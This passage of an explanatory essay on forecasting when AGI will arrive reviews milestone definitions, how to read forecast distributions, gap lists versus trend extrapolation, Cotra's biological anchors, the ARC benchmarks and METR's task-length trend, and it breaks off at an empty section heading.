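# AGI by 2030? How forecasts should treat the abilities AI still lacks

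## What is forecast, and by what methods

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the range of cognitive work, from keeping accounts to planning an experiment. There is no settled test for it, but AI companies and independent researchers still forecast when it will arrive, mostly by one of two methods. Some list the abilities that AI still lacks and estimate how long each will take to develop. Others measure how fast AI is improving and extend that trend to a chosen level. Both methods can help estimate whether AGI will arrive this decade, meaning by 31 December 2030.

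According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term AGI in 1997, and it spread in the 2000s as a name for competence in many domains at once, which even a strong chess program lacks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." That wording has financial consequences. Under an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI, but it is unclear how the panel would decide. The article also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people change what counts as real intelligence each time a machine achieves it. If he is right, two forecasts of "AGI" made twenty years apart may disagree only because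 the forecasters had different machines in mind.

### The milestones

Careful forecasters therefore predict when narrower events will happen, two of which concern the breadth of an AI's abilities. One is an AI scoring above 95% on the AGI Score, which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors introduced in October 2025. The score averages an AI's results on ten human cognitive abilities, from 0 to 100%. This threshold is demanding because an AI that fails completely at one ability can score at most 90%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, prefers a less demanding threshold he calls "Minimal AGI", which is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" also covers exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*.

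The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, starts with one occupation and then broadens its scope. Its Automated Coder (AC) is an AI that a leading AI company would keep over its human software engineers if it had to give up one or the other. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives a more exact definition, under which the AI, using 5% of the company's computing power and no human coders, must be as productive as the human coders would be without AI.

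A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also needs research taste, the group's term for skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say the company has a SAR when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI.

Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) equals or beats the best human specialists in practically every kind of cognitive work. For modelling, the AI Futures Project imagines such a system placed in the present day, with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. The system must then be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at once. Using present-day jobs is useful because it keeps the standard fixed as AI changes the work.

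Full automation of labour goes further again, since it takes in physical work. A TED-AI without a robot body cannot lay a pipe.

The milestones from the Automated Coder to full automation are roughly in order of difficulty. The two breadth milestones are harder to place in that order. A system might replace a company's programmers but fail at visual tasks that most adults find trivial, which would make it an Automated Coder but not a Minimal AGI. And an AI with the full range of an ordinary person's abilities still could not replace the world's best researchers.

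One person can give dates years apart without contradicting himself if the dates are for different milestones. Legg gave Minimal AGI even odds by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after that. On those figures, Minimal AGI comes this decade and full AGI more likely than not comes in the next. At the turn of 2026, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had a median of mid-2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI.

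Definitions do not explain every such difference, though. In a 2023 survey of AI academics, which the AI Futures Project cites, the median forecast was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming people at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Since occupations are made of tasks, a machine that beats people at every task ought already to be able to do every job. The 69-year gap probably reflects how respondents interpreted the questions, as it can hardly reflect a difference in difficulty. Framing had large effects elsewhere in the survey too. Respondents gave different forecasts when asked for the probability of a milestone by a certain year than when asked for the year that matched a certain probability.

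Some timelines are for things other than capabilities. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) separates when a system is developed from when it affects the physical world, and both from the point after which human decisions can no longer change how things go. A company could have a TED-AI in its data centre for some time before anybody outside lost a job to it.

### Reading a timeline

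A timeline is a probability distribution over dates. As of December 2025, Lifland's timeline for the Automated Coder had 10% of the probability before mid-2027, 50% before mid-2032 (the median) and 90% before 2085. The median is five years after the 10% point and more than fifty years before the 90% point. This skew makes sense if one thinks present methods will either get there fairly soon or stall for a length of time nobody can yet estimate. A 2032 median still allows a substantial chance of arrival this decade. A straight line between the 10% and 50% points gives a little under 40% by the end of 2030.

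The median is easy to confuse with the mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2026 gives some milestone a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, because that is when the running total first passes 50%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is 45%. A headline writer could summarize this same forecast as "AGI next year" or "AGI not before the 2030s".

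News coverage of *AI 2027* confused two different statistics. The year in the title was a modal year. When the scenario appeared in April 2025, the median of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Newspapers, including the Guardian and the Independent, later compared the modal year with the output of a new model and reported the difference as a change of mind. But the new output was the date the model produces when every input takes its median value, and it used Lifland's inputs, though the newspapers took it for Kokotajlo's view. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects the coverage and reports that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030.

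Some forecasts include the chance that governments or companies will slow AI down on purpose, while others assume that nobody will. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made their dates conditional on development "going as fast as is technically feasible." They admitted that they had not been clear about this before. The AI Futures Project's supplementary materials had implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of the forecasters were explicitly assuming there would be none.

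The two kinds of forecast can differ widely. Suppose a milestone has a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 if nobody slows development and a 20% chance if somebody does. If the chance of a deliberate slowdown is 25%, the forecast of what will happen is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20%, or 50%. Quoting the 60% as a plain prediction leaves out the chance that people will choose to slow development.

Cutoff dates need the same care. "Before 2030" excludes 2030 itself, which lowers the figure from 45% to 37% in the invented distribution above. "By 2030" can mean by the first day of that year or by the last. Lifland and colleagues write "before 2028", so their figure covers arrivals only up to the end of 2027 and is a lower limit for the decade.

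Some researchers doubt that a central date is much use. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg, treat human-level AGI as one stretch of a continuum of machine intelligence. They point out that under exponential or faster growth, uncertainty widens so quickly that a mean or median prediction "may not be very informative for decision-making." This is a fair warning about planning for a single year, but it is still reasonable to ask whether AGI will arrive by 2030, because the probability of arrival by a fixed date already covers every possible arrival date up to then.

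### Listing gaps and extending trends

The two methods are easiest to compare on a small invented case. The milestone is an AI that a publisher could use to replace its literary translators, and the date is December 2026.

Gap analysis starts from what the translators can do and the AI cannot. The forecaster finds that the AI fails to keep a consistent style over a whole novel, does not retain an editor's corrections from one book to the next, and misreads authors' handwritten notes. She allows two years for the style, five for the corrections and one for the handwriting. Researchers can work on all three at once, so she forecasts December 2031, when she expects the slowest to be finished.

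Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend forward. For example, someone might find in December 2026 that an AI can translate ten pages without a serious mistake, and that this number has doubled every eight months. A 640-page novel is six doublings away, since 10 × 2⁶ = 640. Six doublings take 48 months, so the forecast is December 2030.

The gap list's obvious weakness is that it has no timeline. If a forecaster observes that an AI forgets corrections and predicts that a fix will take five years, rather than one or fifteen, that number comes from her own judgement. Real lists often omit the number altogether. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Hassabis naming reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and consistency across different kinds of task as missing. His list is an informed account of what was wrong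 with the models of the time, but without a timeline it is not yet a forecast.

Lists of missing abilities also mislead when forecasters wrongly assume that the abilities will arrive independently. If each of the translator's three missing abilities has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and the three are independent, the chance of having them all is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, about 34%. If one advance would deliver all three, the chance is close to 70%. A forecaster who assumes independence can make any milestone look remote by splitting the missing abilities into more items. Kokotajlo is impatient with such lists. He describes the past ten years as "one vaunted limitation after another being overcome", though he exempts two limitations, discussed below.

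A trend can be extrapolated to a date, but it may not measure the missing ability. The colleague's page count tracks steadiness over long texts, not whether the AI retains an editor's corrections, and it could keep doubling until 2040 without that ability ever appearing. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies a crucial disagreement on this point between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. They differ over how well benchmarks (standard tests of AI) indicate progress towards human-level AI. Two people can therefore agree about next year's test scores and still differ by decades on when AGI will arrive.

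Of the trends used in forecasts, those in AI's inputs are the furthest removed from the milestones being predicted. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth rates: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a thousandfold over three years. This is a reasonable estimate of inputs, but they allow that capabilities might grow exponentially with effective compute, only linearly, or anywhere in between.

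Extrapolating a trend to forecast AGI also requires choosing a threshold. The AI Futures Project extended the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, and found that it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. But the group acknowledges that nobody knows what revenue would count as AGI, and that growth in every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. Its rule of thumb is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Its best guess is that quantitative extrapolation has a better record than intuition alone, which is some reason to prefer a trend to a bare list, but not to ignore a gap that the trend does not measure.

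A gap is any ability that people have and current AI lacks or has only weakly. How much a gap matters depends on whether it is a bottleneck, meaning that developers must close it before a stated milestone can arrive. The translating AI's trouble with handwriting is only a gap, because the publisher can pay a typist. Its failure to retain corrections may well be a bottleneck, if editors will not accept making the same ones in every book. If the forecaster had estimated that the handwriting problem would take ten years to solve, that estimate should not have changed her forecast date.

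Kokotajlo takes two of AI's limitations seriously: continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after a model's release, and data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. In December 2025 he thought progress on both might have covered only a small fraction of the distance to the human level, but he was unsure that AI needs either one to speed up AI research dramatically. Developers might make up for poor continual learning by giving models very large stores of notes, updating the models regularly and training them quickly on new tasks. A company could also pool what all its working agents had learned.

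How much a missing ability should affect a forecast depends on the milestone being forecast. If such workarounds are good enough, continual learning is not a bottleneck for the Automated Coder, or perhaps even for the Superhuman AI Researcher. It is still a bottleneck for AGI defined as matching people across the range of cognitive abilities, because learning from experience is one of those abilities. Similarly, a company could perhaps automate its research with AI that has weak vision, but such an AI would not qualify as a TED-AI.

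## Before 2025: earlier lists of missing abilities

Forecasters were using both methods well before 2025, and enough time has passed to check much of what they wrote. The most influential trend forecast was Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to predict the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She thought it about 90% likely that the methods of 2020 would suffice, given enough computing power, so she estimated when somebody could afford that much rather than starting from a list of missing abilities.

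### Dating AI by the price of computation

Cotra first had to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train such a system, and she used the human brain as a guide. Her central estimate was that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person reaches age 32 after roughly 10⁹ seconds, by which time the brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. She raised this "lifetime" figure by several factors of ten, partly because developers could already afford training runs of nearly that size and nothing transformative had come of them. Human designs also tend to be less efficient than nature's.

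For three of her other anchors she imagined a neural network somewhat larger than a brain and used a formula:

training operations = F × H × N

F is the number of operations per second of experience, about 10¹⁶. H is the "horizon", the seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped. N is the number of horizons in the training run, which grows with the size of the network. She was most uncertain about H. If a model can learn from predicting the next word, H is about a second, but if it has to finish a research project before anyone can tell whether it did well, H could be months or years.

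Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* lists the median for each anchor, and Cotra gave each a weight for how plausible she found it:

| Anchor | Basis | Operations to train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
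| Medium horizon | Feedback within 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the chance that every anchor was too low.

Cotra then projected how much computation developers could afford each year. She expected its price to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two or three. She expected spending on the largest training run to climb quickly until 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She compared the computation developers could afford with the amount each anchor required, and arrived at a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100.

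Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared these inputs with what happened. Cotra had expected "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ operations, about 11.5 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 10²³ used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, developers would reach the anchor around 2041 at 3.6-fold growth a year, ignoring Cotra's later slowdowns, and around 2031 at 10.7-fold.

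Most of the error came from algorithms, which improved about threefold a year, while Cotra had expected about 30%. She had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed that progress toward transformative AI would be even slower, because researchers can't work on it directly as they can on a narrow benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

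Alexander is encouraged that a later version of the model, rerun with the measured growth rates, gives 2030. This counts somewhat in the method's favour, but the rerun used data that nobody had in 2020. Half of the calculation, the amount of computation required, is still untested because nobody can check it until the AI arrives. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected at the time that the anchors meant little and that some new paradigm would make the whole calculation obsolete. Alexander judges that no such paradigm had appeared by early 2026, but that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner than the 2050s.

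By then, Cotra (2022), in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, had already brought her median forward from about 2050 to about 2040. She also raised the chance of arrival by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and put the chance by 2030 at 15%. Part of the revision corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. At the rate she assumed, prices would take about eight years to fall that far. But the reason she ranked first was a less demanding milestone. She had been picturing AI that could do nearly all remote work, especially science, and now thought that automating AI research would be enough. If people need ten years to build an AI scientist, and AI that does AI research makes them ten times faster, the work takes one year.

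In her 2022 update, Cotra also gave less weight to one missing ability, learning unfamiliar skills quickly. She had thought a transformative model would need this ability, which suggested long horizons and expensive training. She now doubted that the first such models would need it, though she saw little sign that AI had acquired it. In a footnote, she wrote that a model trained on various video games would show evidence of the ability if it could play an unseen game decently after a few hours.

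### Chollet's puzzles

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, defined intelligence as the ability to learn unfamiliar things efficiently. He objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks, because developers with unlimited training data can give a program as much skill as they like. A program that beats a chess master after ten million games has more skill than a child who plays passably after twenty, but by Chollet's definition the child may well be more intelligent. On this view, scaling up AI raises its scores without making it more efficient at learning unfamiliar things.

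Chollet's test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair showing a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid (Melanie Mitchell, *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Chollet designed 1,000 puzzles by hand and kept 200 private so that nobody could train on their answers.

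For four years Chollet looked right. GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI in 2020, and GPT-4o, a much more capable model, scored 5% in 2024, according to his figures, which Willison (2024) quotes. OpenAI's o1, trained to reason at length before answering, reached 32%. The researcher Jeremy Berman got 53% by combining an ordinary language model with an evolutionary search and a code interpreter, as Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* recounts.

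In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's test. With 172 times as much computation it scored 87.5%, roughly halving its errors. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), from ARC Prize, the organisation Chollet co-founded to run the test, called this a "step-function increase" and noted that o3 had trained on the public puzzles. Chollet had been right that bigger models of the old kind would not reach such scores. But o3, a new kind of model that was still a neural network, reached them five years after he set the test.

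ARC Prize responded with harder tests. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reported an early expectation that o3 might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would score over 95%. According to the blogger ddxgz in *Gap between human frontier models*, models had almost saturated ARC-AGI-2 too by March 2026.

ARC-AGI-3, released that month, replaced the grids with small games in which the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal without instructions. This is reasonably close to the test in Cotra's footnote. People can solve all of the games. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two of the best models of the spring scored 0.43% and 0.18%.

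Before the end of the year, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did so in a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. In the first set-up, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra has overtaken people on this measure.

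ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are closed worlds with fixed rules, unlike most real work. There is also a dispute about the older puzzles. *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that solves one has learned a rule it can reuse in closely related cases. Still, the claim that AI "cannot learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person" was precise, and in this form it held true for less than nine months.

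### LeCun, Marcus and the case against scale

In a June 2022 position paper, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, identified a different gap: AI lacked a "world model", a knowledge of how the world behaves that is learned mostly by watching, and could not use one to plan at several levels of detail. He argued that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because the teenager already has this knowledge. He did not think scale would help, because language models predict discrete fragments of text, whereas the physical world is continuous and its details are unpredictable. The models also had no way to compare several courses of action before choosing one.

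From 2023 LeCun added a mathematical argument. If each step of an answer has a probability e of an unrecoverable error, the chance of getting all n steps right is (1 − e)ⁿ. When e is 1%, that chance is 37% for a hundred steps and about one in 23,000 for a thousand. The formula is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. Reasoning models such as o1 learned to detect and correct their mistakes, which is why they can work through very long chains of steps.

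The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought AI lacked symbols, meaning explicit rules and variables like those that let a person who understands addition add any two numbers. In 2018 he published a list of ten limits of deep learning, including its need for large amounts of data and its unreliability outside familiar cases. In 2022 he argued that scaling trends measured how well models predict words, not how well they understand language or how truthful they are. He proposed combining neural networks with symbolic programs.

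ARC Prize's account of Astra partly supports both LeCun and Marcus. Astra built up a picture of how each game worked and used it to plan, much as LeCun said an intelligent system must. It did this in its own compact algebraic notation, and when it had a code interpreter, it wrote maze solvers and search programs. This is close to the hybrid Marcus had asked for, though he had expected people to design it rather than the model to write the symbols itself. Games on a grid cannot settle LeCun's harder claim, which is about learning from continuous video.

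### What became of the other gaps

In early 2023, by contrast, staff at Conjecture, an AI safety company, wrote that they could think of no obstacle to AGI likely to last more than six months once developers tried to remove it. They asked readers who disagreed to say so without naming the obstacle. One reader still named one, coping with situations unlike the training data, gave self-driving cars as an example, and predicted no AGI for twenty years. The example is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities, but the prediction runs until 2043 and could still prove correct.

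The six-month rule fails on ARC alone, since researchers had competed publicly on the original puzzles since 2020. Four other gaps had mixed histories.

Models learned multi-step arithmetic quickly. In 2020 GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but got only about 9% of five-digit sums right. The next year OpenAI released GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps each. The company extended the trend for its simplest training method and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3, to solve 80% of them. GPT-4 solved 92% in March 2023. The main change was getting models to write out their working, though this helped only models that were already large. For very long sums, models can now use a calculator or write a program. The trend was far too pessimistic because somebody found a better method, which is also why lists of missing abilities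 are often too pessimistic.

At first, models could not take in long documents. GPT-3 could take in about 1,500 words at once. By mid-2023 some models accepted whole books, but researchers found that they often missed facts in the middle. In February 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could find a planted sentence in around 700,000 words more than 99% of the time. These gains came mostly from better engineering and training. But finding a sentence is easier than keeping track of a long piece of work, and Astra's two scores show how much that still depends on the way a system manages its memory. Whether a model can keep learning from such work is a separate question, which became prominent in 2025.

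Blocksworld is a cleaner test of planning, in which the solver must list the moves that turn one arrangement of blocks into another. In 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the problems, and almost none when researchers disguised the same problems with unfamiliar words. In September 2024, an early version of o1 solved 98% of the plain problems and 53% of the disguised ones, but only 24% of those that took twenty moves or more. Conventional planning software could already solve such problems. The models again improved because of training for long reasoning, and by late 2026 planning in small closed worlds is largely no longer a gap. Planning in open-ended settings has not been tested as decisively.

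Of the abilities on Marcus's list, factual reliability has remained a problem the longest, even though developers have had strong commercial reasons to fix it. On TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for people, and larger models tended to do worse. In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4o on short, obscure factual questions, and the model answered 38% correctly. Giving models a search engine helped far more than making them bigger, but in late 2026 they still state falsehoods confidently.

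Any such record is biased toward abilities that are easy to test. *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay from late 2024, points out that these tasks, which need little context and have a clear right answer, are also the easiest to train AI on. The essay's examples of what AI could not do included writing a tightly plotted novel, troubleshooting a struggling team and managing a room of eight-year-olds. Most of these had no benchmark, so no one could report that AI had passed. A commenter replied that several were problems of access, and that an AI given the team's emails might do the troubleshooting rather well. That may be true, but lack of access is a less convincing explanation for the novel, because the model already has the materials a novelist works from.

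### How a survey's wording moved the date

Researchers' own forecasts depended heavily on whether the question brought such jobs to mind. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median dates for "every task" and "every occupation" were 69 years apart, and a different group answered each question. A similar survey the year before had put the date for every task at 2060. That forecast therefore became 13 years earlier over a year that included the release of ChatGPT, a far smaller change than the one produced by the different wording.

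The group asked about all occupations had also prepared differently. They had first given dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then thought of one likely to be among the last to be automated, so in effect they had done a small gap analysis. We cannot tell from the survey how much of the 69 years came from that exercise, but its possible effect is a reason to be careful with any date someone gives right after listing what AI cannot do.

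## Spring 2025: task length and the time added for gaps

Better numbers became available for both methods in spring 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, published a trend in the length of the tasks they can complete. A few weeks later, a supplement to *AI 2027* combined that trend with a list of missing abilities and estimated how many months it would take AI to gain each one. Earlier lists had mostly lacked such estimates.

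### How METR measures task length

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out a shell script from four file names, takes a person about three seconds. One of the longest, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of thirty, takes eight hours.

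METR timed professionals with an average of about five years' experience, and took the geometric mean of their successful attempts as the length of each task. For 21 tasks it had no human times and relied on researchers' estimates. Each AI then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives h and β, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

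For OpenAI's o3, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. If we assume a factor of five, the curve gives o3 an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task, 50% for a 110-minute task and 20% for a task of about nine hours.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so the odds on a single task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

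The last step was to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. It appeared to double faster among models from 2024 onwards, about every 143 days, but that estimate used only a handful of models.

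### From two hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to tasks of one working month, or 167 hours. They chose a month partly because new employees start to be useful after about that long, so an AI that could complete month-long tasks might also be able to learn how a company works.

A month is 10,020 minutes, about 91 times o3's horizon, and it takes 6.5 doublings to multiply something by 91. Starting from o3's release in April 2025, the two doubling times give:

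- 6.5 × 207 days ≈ 1,350 days, or December 2028
- 6.5 × 143 days ≈ 930 days, or November 2027

METR's own central estimate at the slower rate was mid-2029, because o3 was above the fitted line. Requiring 80% reliability adds another 2.3 doublings, or sixteen months at the slower rate and eleven at the faster one. Even the latest of these dates is before the end of 2030.

The amount of work in a "month" is also uncertain. METR tested models on its own unfinished software work, which took outside contractors 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times. If the same ratio holds for long projects, a task that METR counts as a month would take a maintainer about nine to 33 hours. Models also did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those with no clear feedback, but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks.

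### Running out of tasks

By early 2026 the best models were passing nearly all of METR's tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task set in January, but it still had few tasks that were too hard for the newest models. Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Cotra (2026) admits in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this already looked much too conservative. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

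Making the tasks longer is expensive. Timing one person on a month-long task takes a month of a professional's work, and one person is a small sample. Human times are therefore guessed more often for long tasks than for short ones. METR's tasks also have to be self-contained, and self-contained work of that length is hard to find because most long projects depend on other people.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. It also found that a systematic error in those times could make individual horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. That error is tolerable for forecasting, because at a doubling time of four months it shifts the date by about five months.

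Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed-up at that time may be an artifact of measuring ability by task length.

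METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes much longer tasks and reports that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A week is two doublings short of a month, so an AI would reach month-long tasks in mid-2027 at that rate, or around the start of 2028 at the old rate of one doubling every 207 days.

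Models did much worse on METR's tasks that depend on judgement. They designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Developers can train a model on millions of problems whose answers a computer can check, but no such check exists for whether an evaluation is worth running. The time horizon mostly tracks progress on verifiable tasks, so it would be a mistake to use it to predict when models will have good judgement.

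### Todd's case for AGI by about 2030

In March 2025, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used METR's trend as part of a broader argument that AGI could well arrive by about 2030. He used "AGI" to mean AI that is at least as good as people at most cognitive tasks. He identified four drivers of progress and expected all of them to last until at least 2028.

One was pretraining, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Each year, developers were using about four times as much computing power, and better algorithms tripled what a given amount of it could achieve, so effective compute grew twelvefold a year. At that rate, it grows about 250,000-fold in five years. That is close to the increase Todd estimated between GPT-2, which could barely stay on one subject for a few paragraphs, and GPT-4. He expected developers to repeat the increase by about 2028,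 with a training run costing some $10 billion.

Reinforcement learning was newer and had more room to grow. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers and strengthen the reasoning that solves them. Todd estimated that the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on computing for this stage of training its R1 model, so a richer company could spend a thousand times as much. Models could also think longer about each question. They had gone from about a minute's worth of useful thought to about an hour's, and Todd expected them to reach a month's.

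The remaining driver was the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools and a memory. Todd thought small gains in reliability would matter a great deal for agents. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a twenty-step task only 12% of the time, but at 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time. Todd used this formula to explain why language models might suddenly become able to manage long tasks, though LeCun had used it to argue that they could not.

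Todd did not think developers could keep increasing the inputs at this pace for long after 2028. A training run ten times larger than the $10 billion one would require hundreds of billions of dollars, comparable to the Apollo programme, and the one after that would require trillions. AI chips might be using 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. The workforce had limits too. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000, and Todd thought steady progress required ever more researchers, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

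He therefore concludes that either AI becomes good enough by about 2030 to pay for its own growth and do much of the research, or progress slows substantially. If he is right, the chance of AGI arriving in any one year is highest in the next few years and falls in the 2030s.

The slowdown may, however, be less severe than Todd suggested. He calculated that if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grew by 50% a year, an advance like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than 14 years, compared with 2.5 at recent rates. But together they would multiply effective compute by 2.25 a year, so the advance would take seven or eight years. It would take about 14 years only if their combined growth were 50% a year. So if AGI needs one more advance of that size after 2030, it could still arrive before 2040.

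Todd gave the two outcomes roughly equal odds, though he admitted his figure ranged from 30% to 80% depending on the day. The fast outcome required AI that could contribute substantially to AI research. He thought it might well take longer to develop AI that could do almost all remote work more cheaply than people, so his 50% is not a forecast of AGI in the full sense.

Todd also gave what he considered the strongest argument against his view. AI might become superhuman at well-defined tasks but remain poor at work that is vague, long and dependent on context, because success at such work can't be checked quickly for use in training. If coding is half of an engineer's job, making it ten times faster doesn't quite double the engineer's output. Revenue might then be too low to pay for larger training runs, which would slow progress. Todd's main reply was METR's trend, which has since continued.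 But METR's results on judgement are much what we would expect if this objection were right, so the extra data have not yet settled the argument.

### Pricing each gap in months

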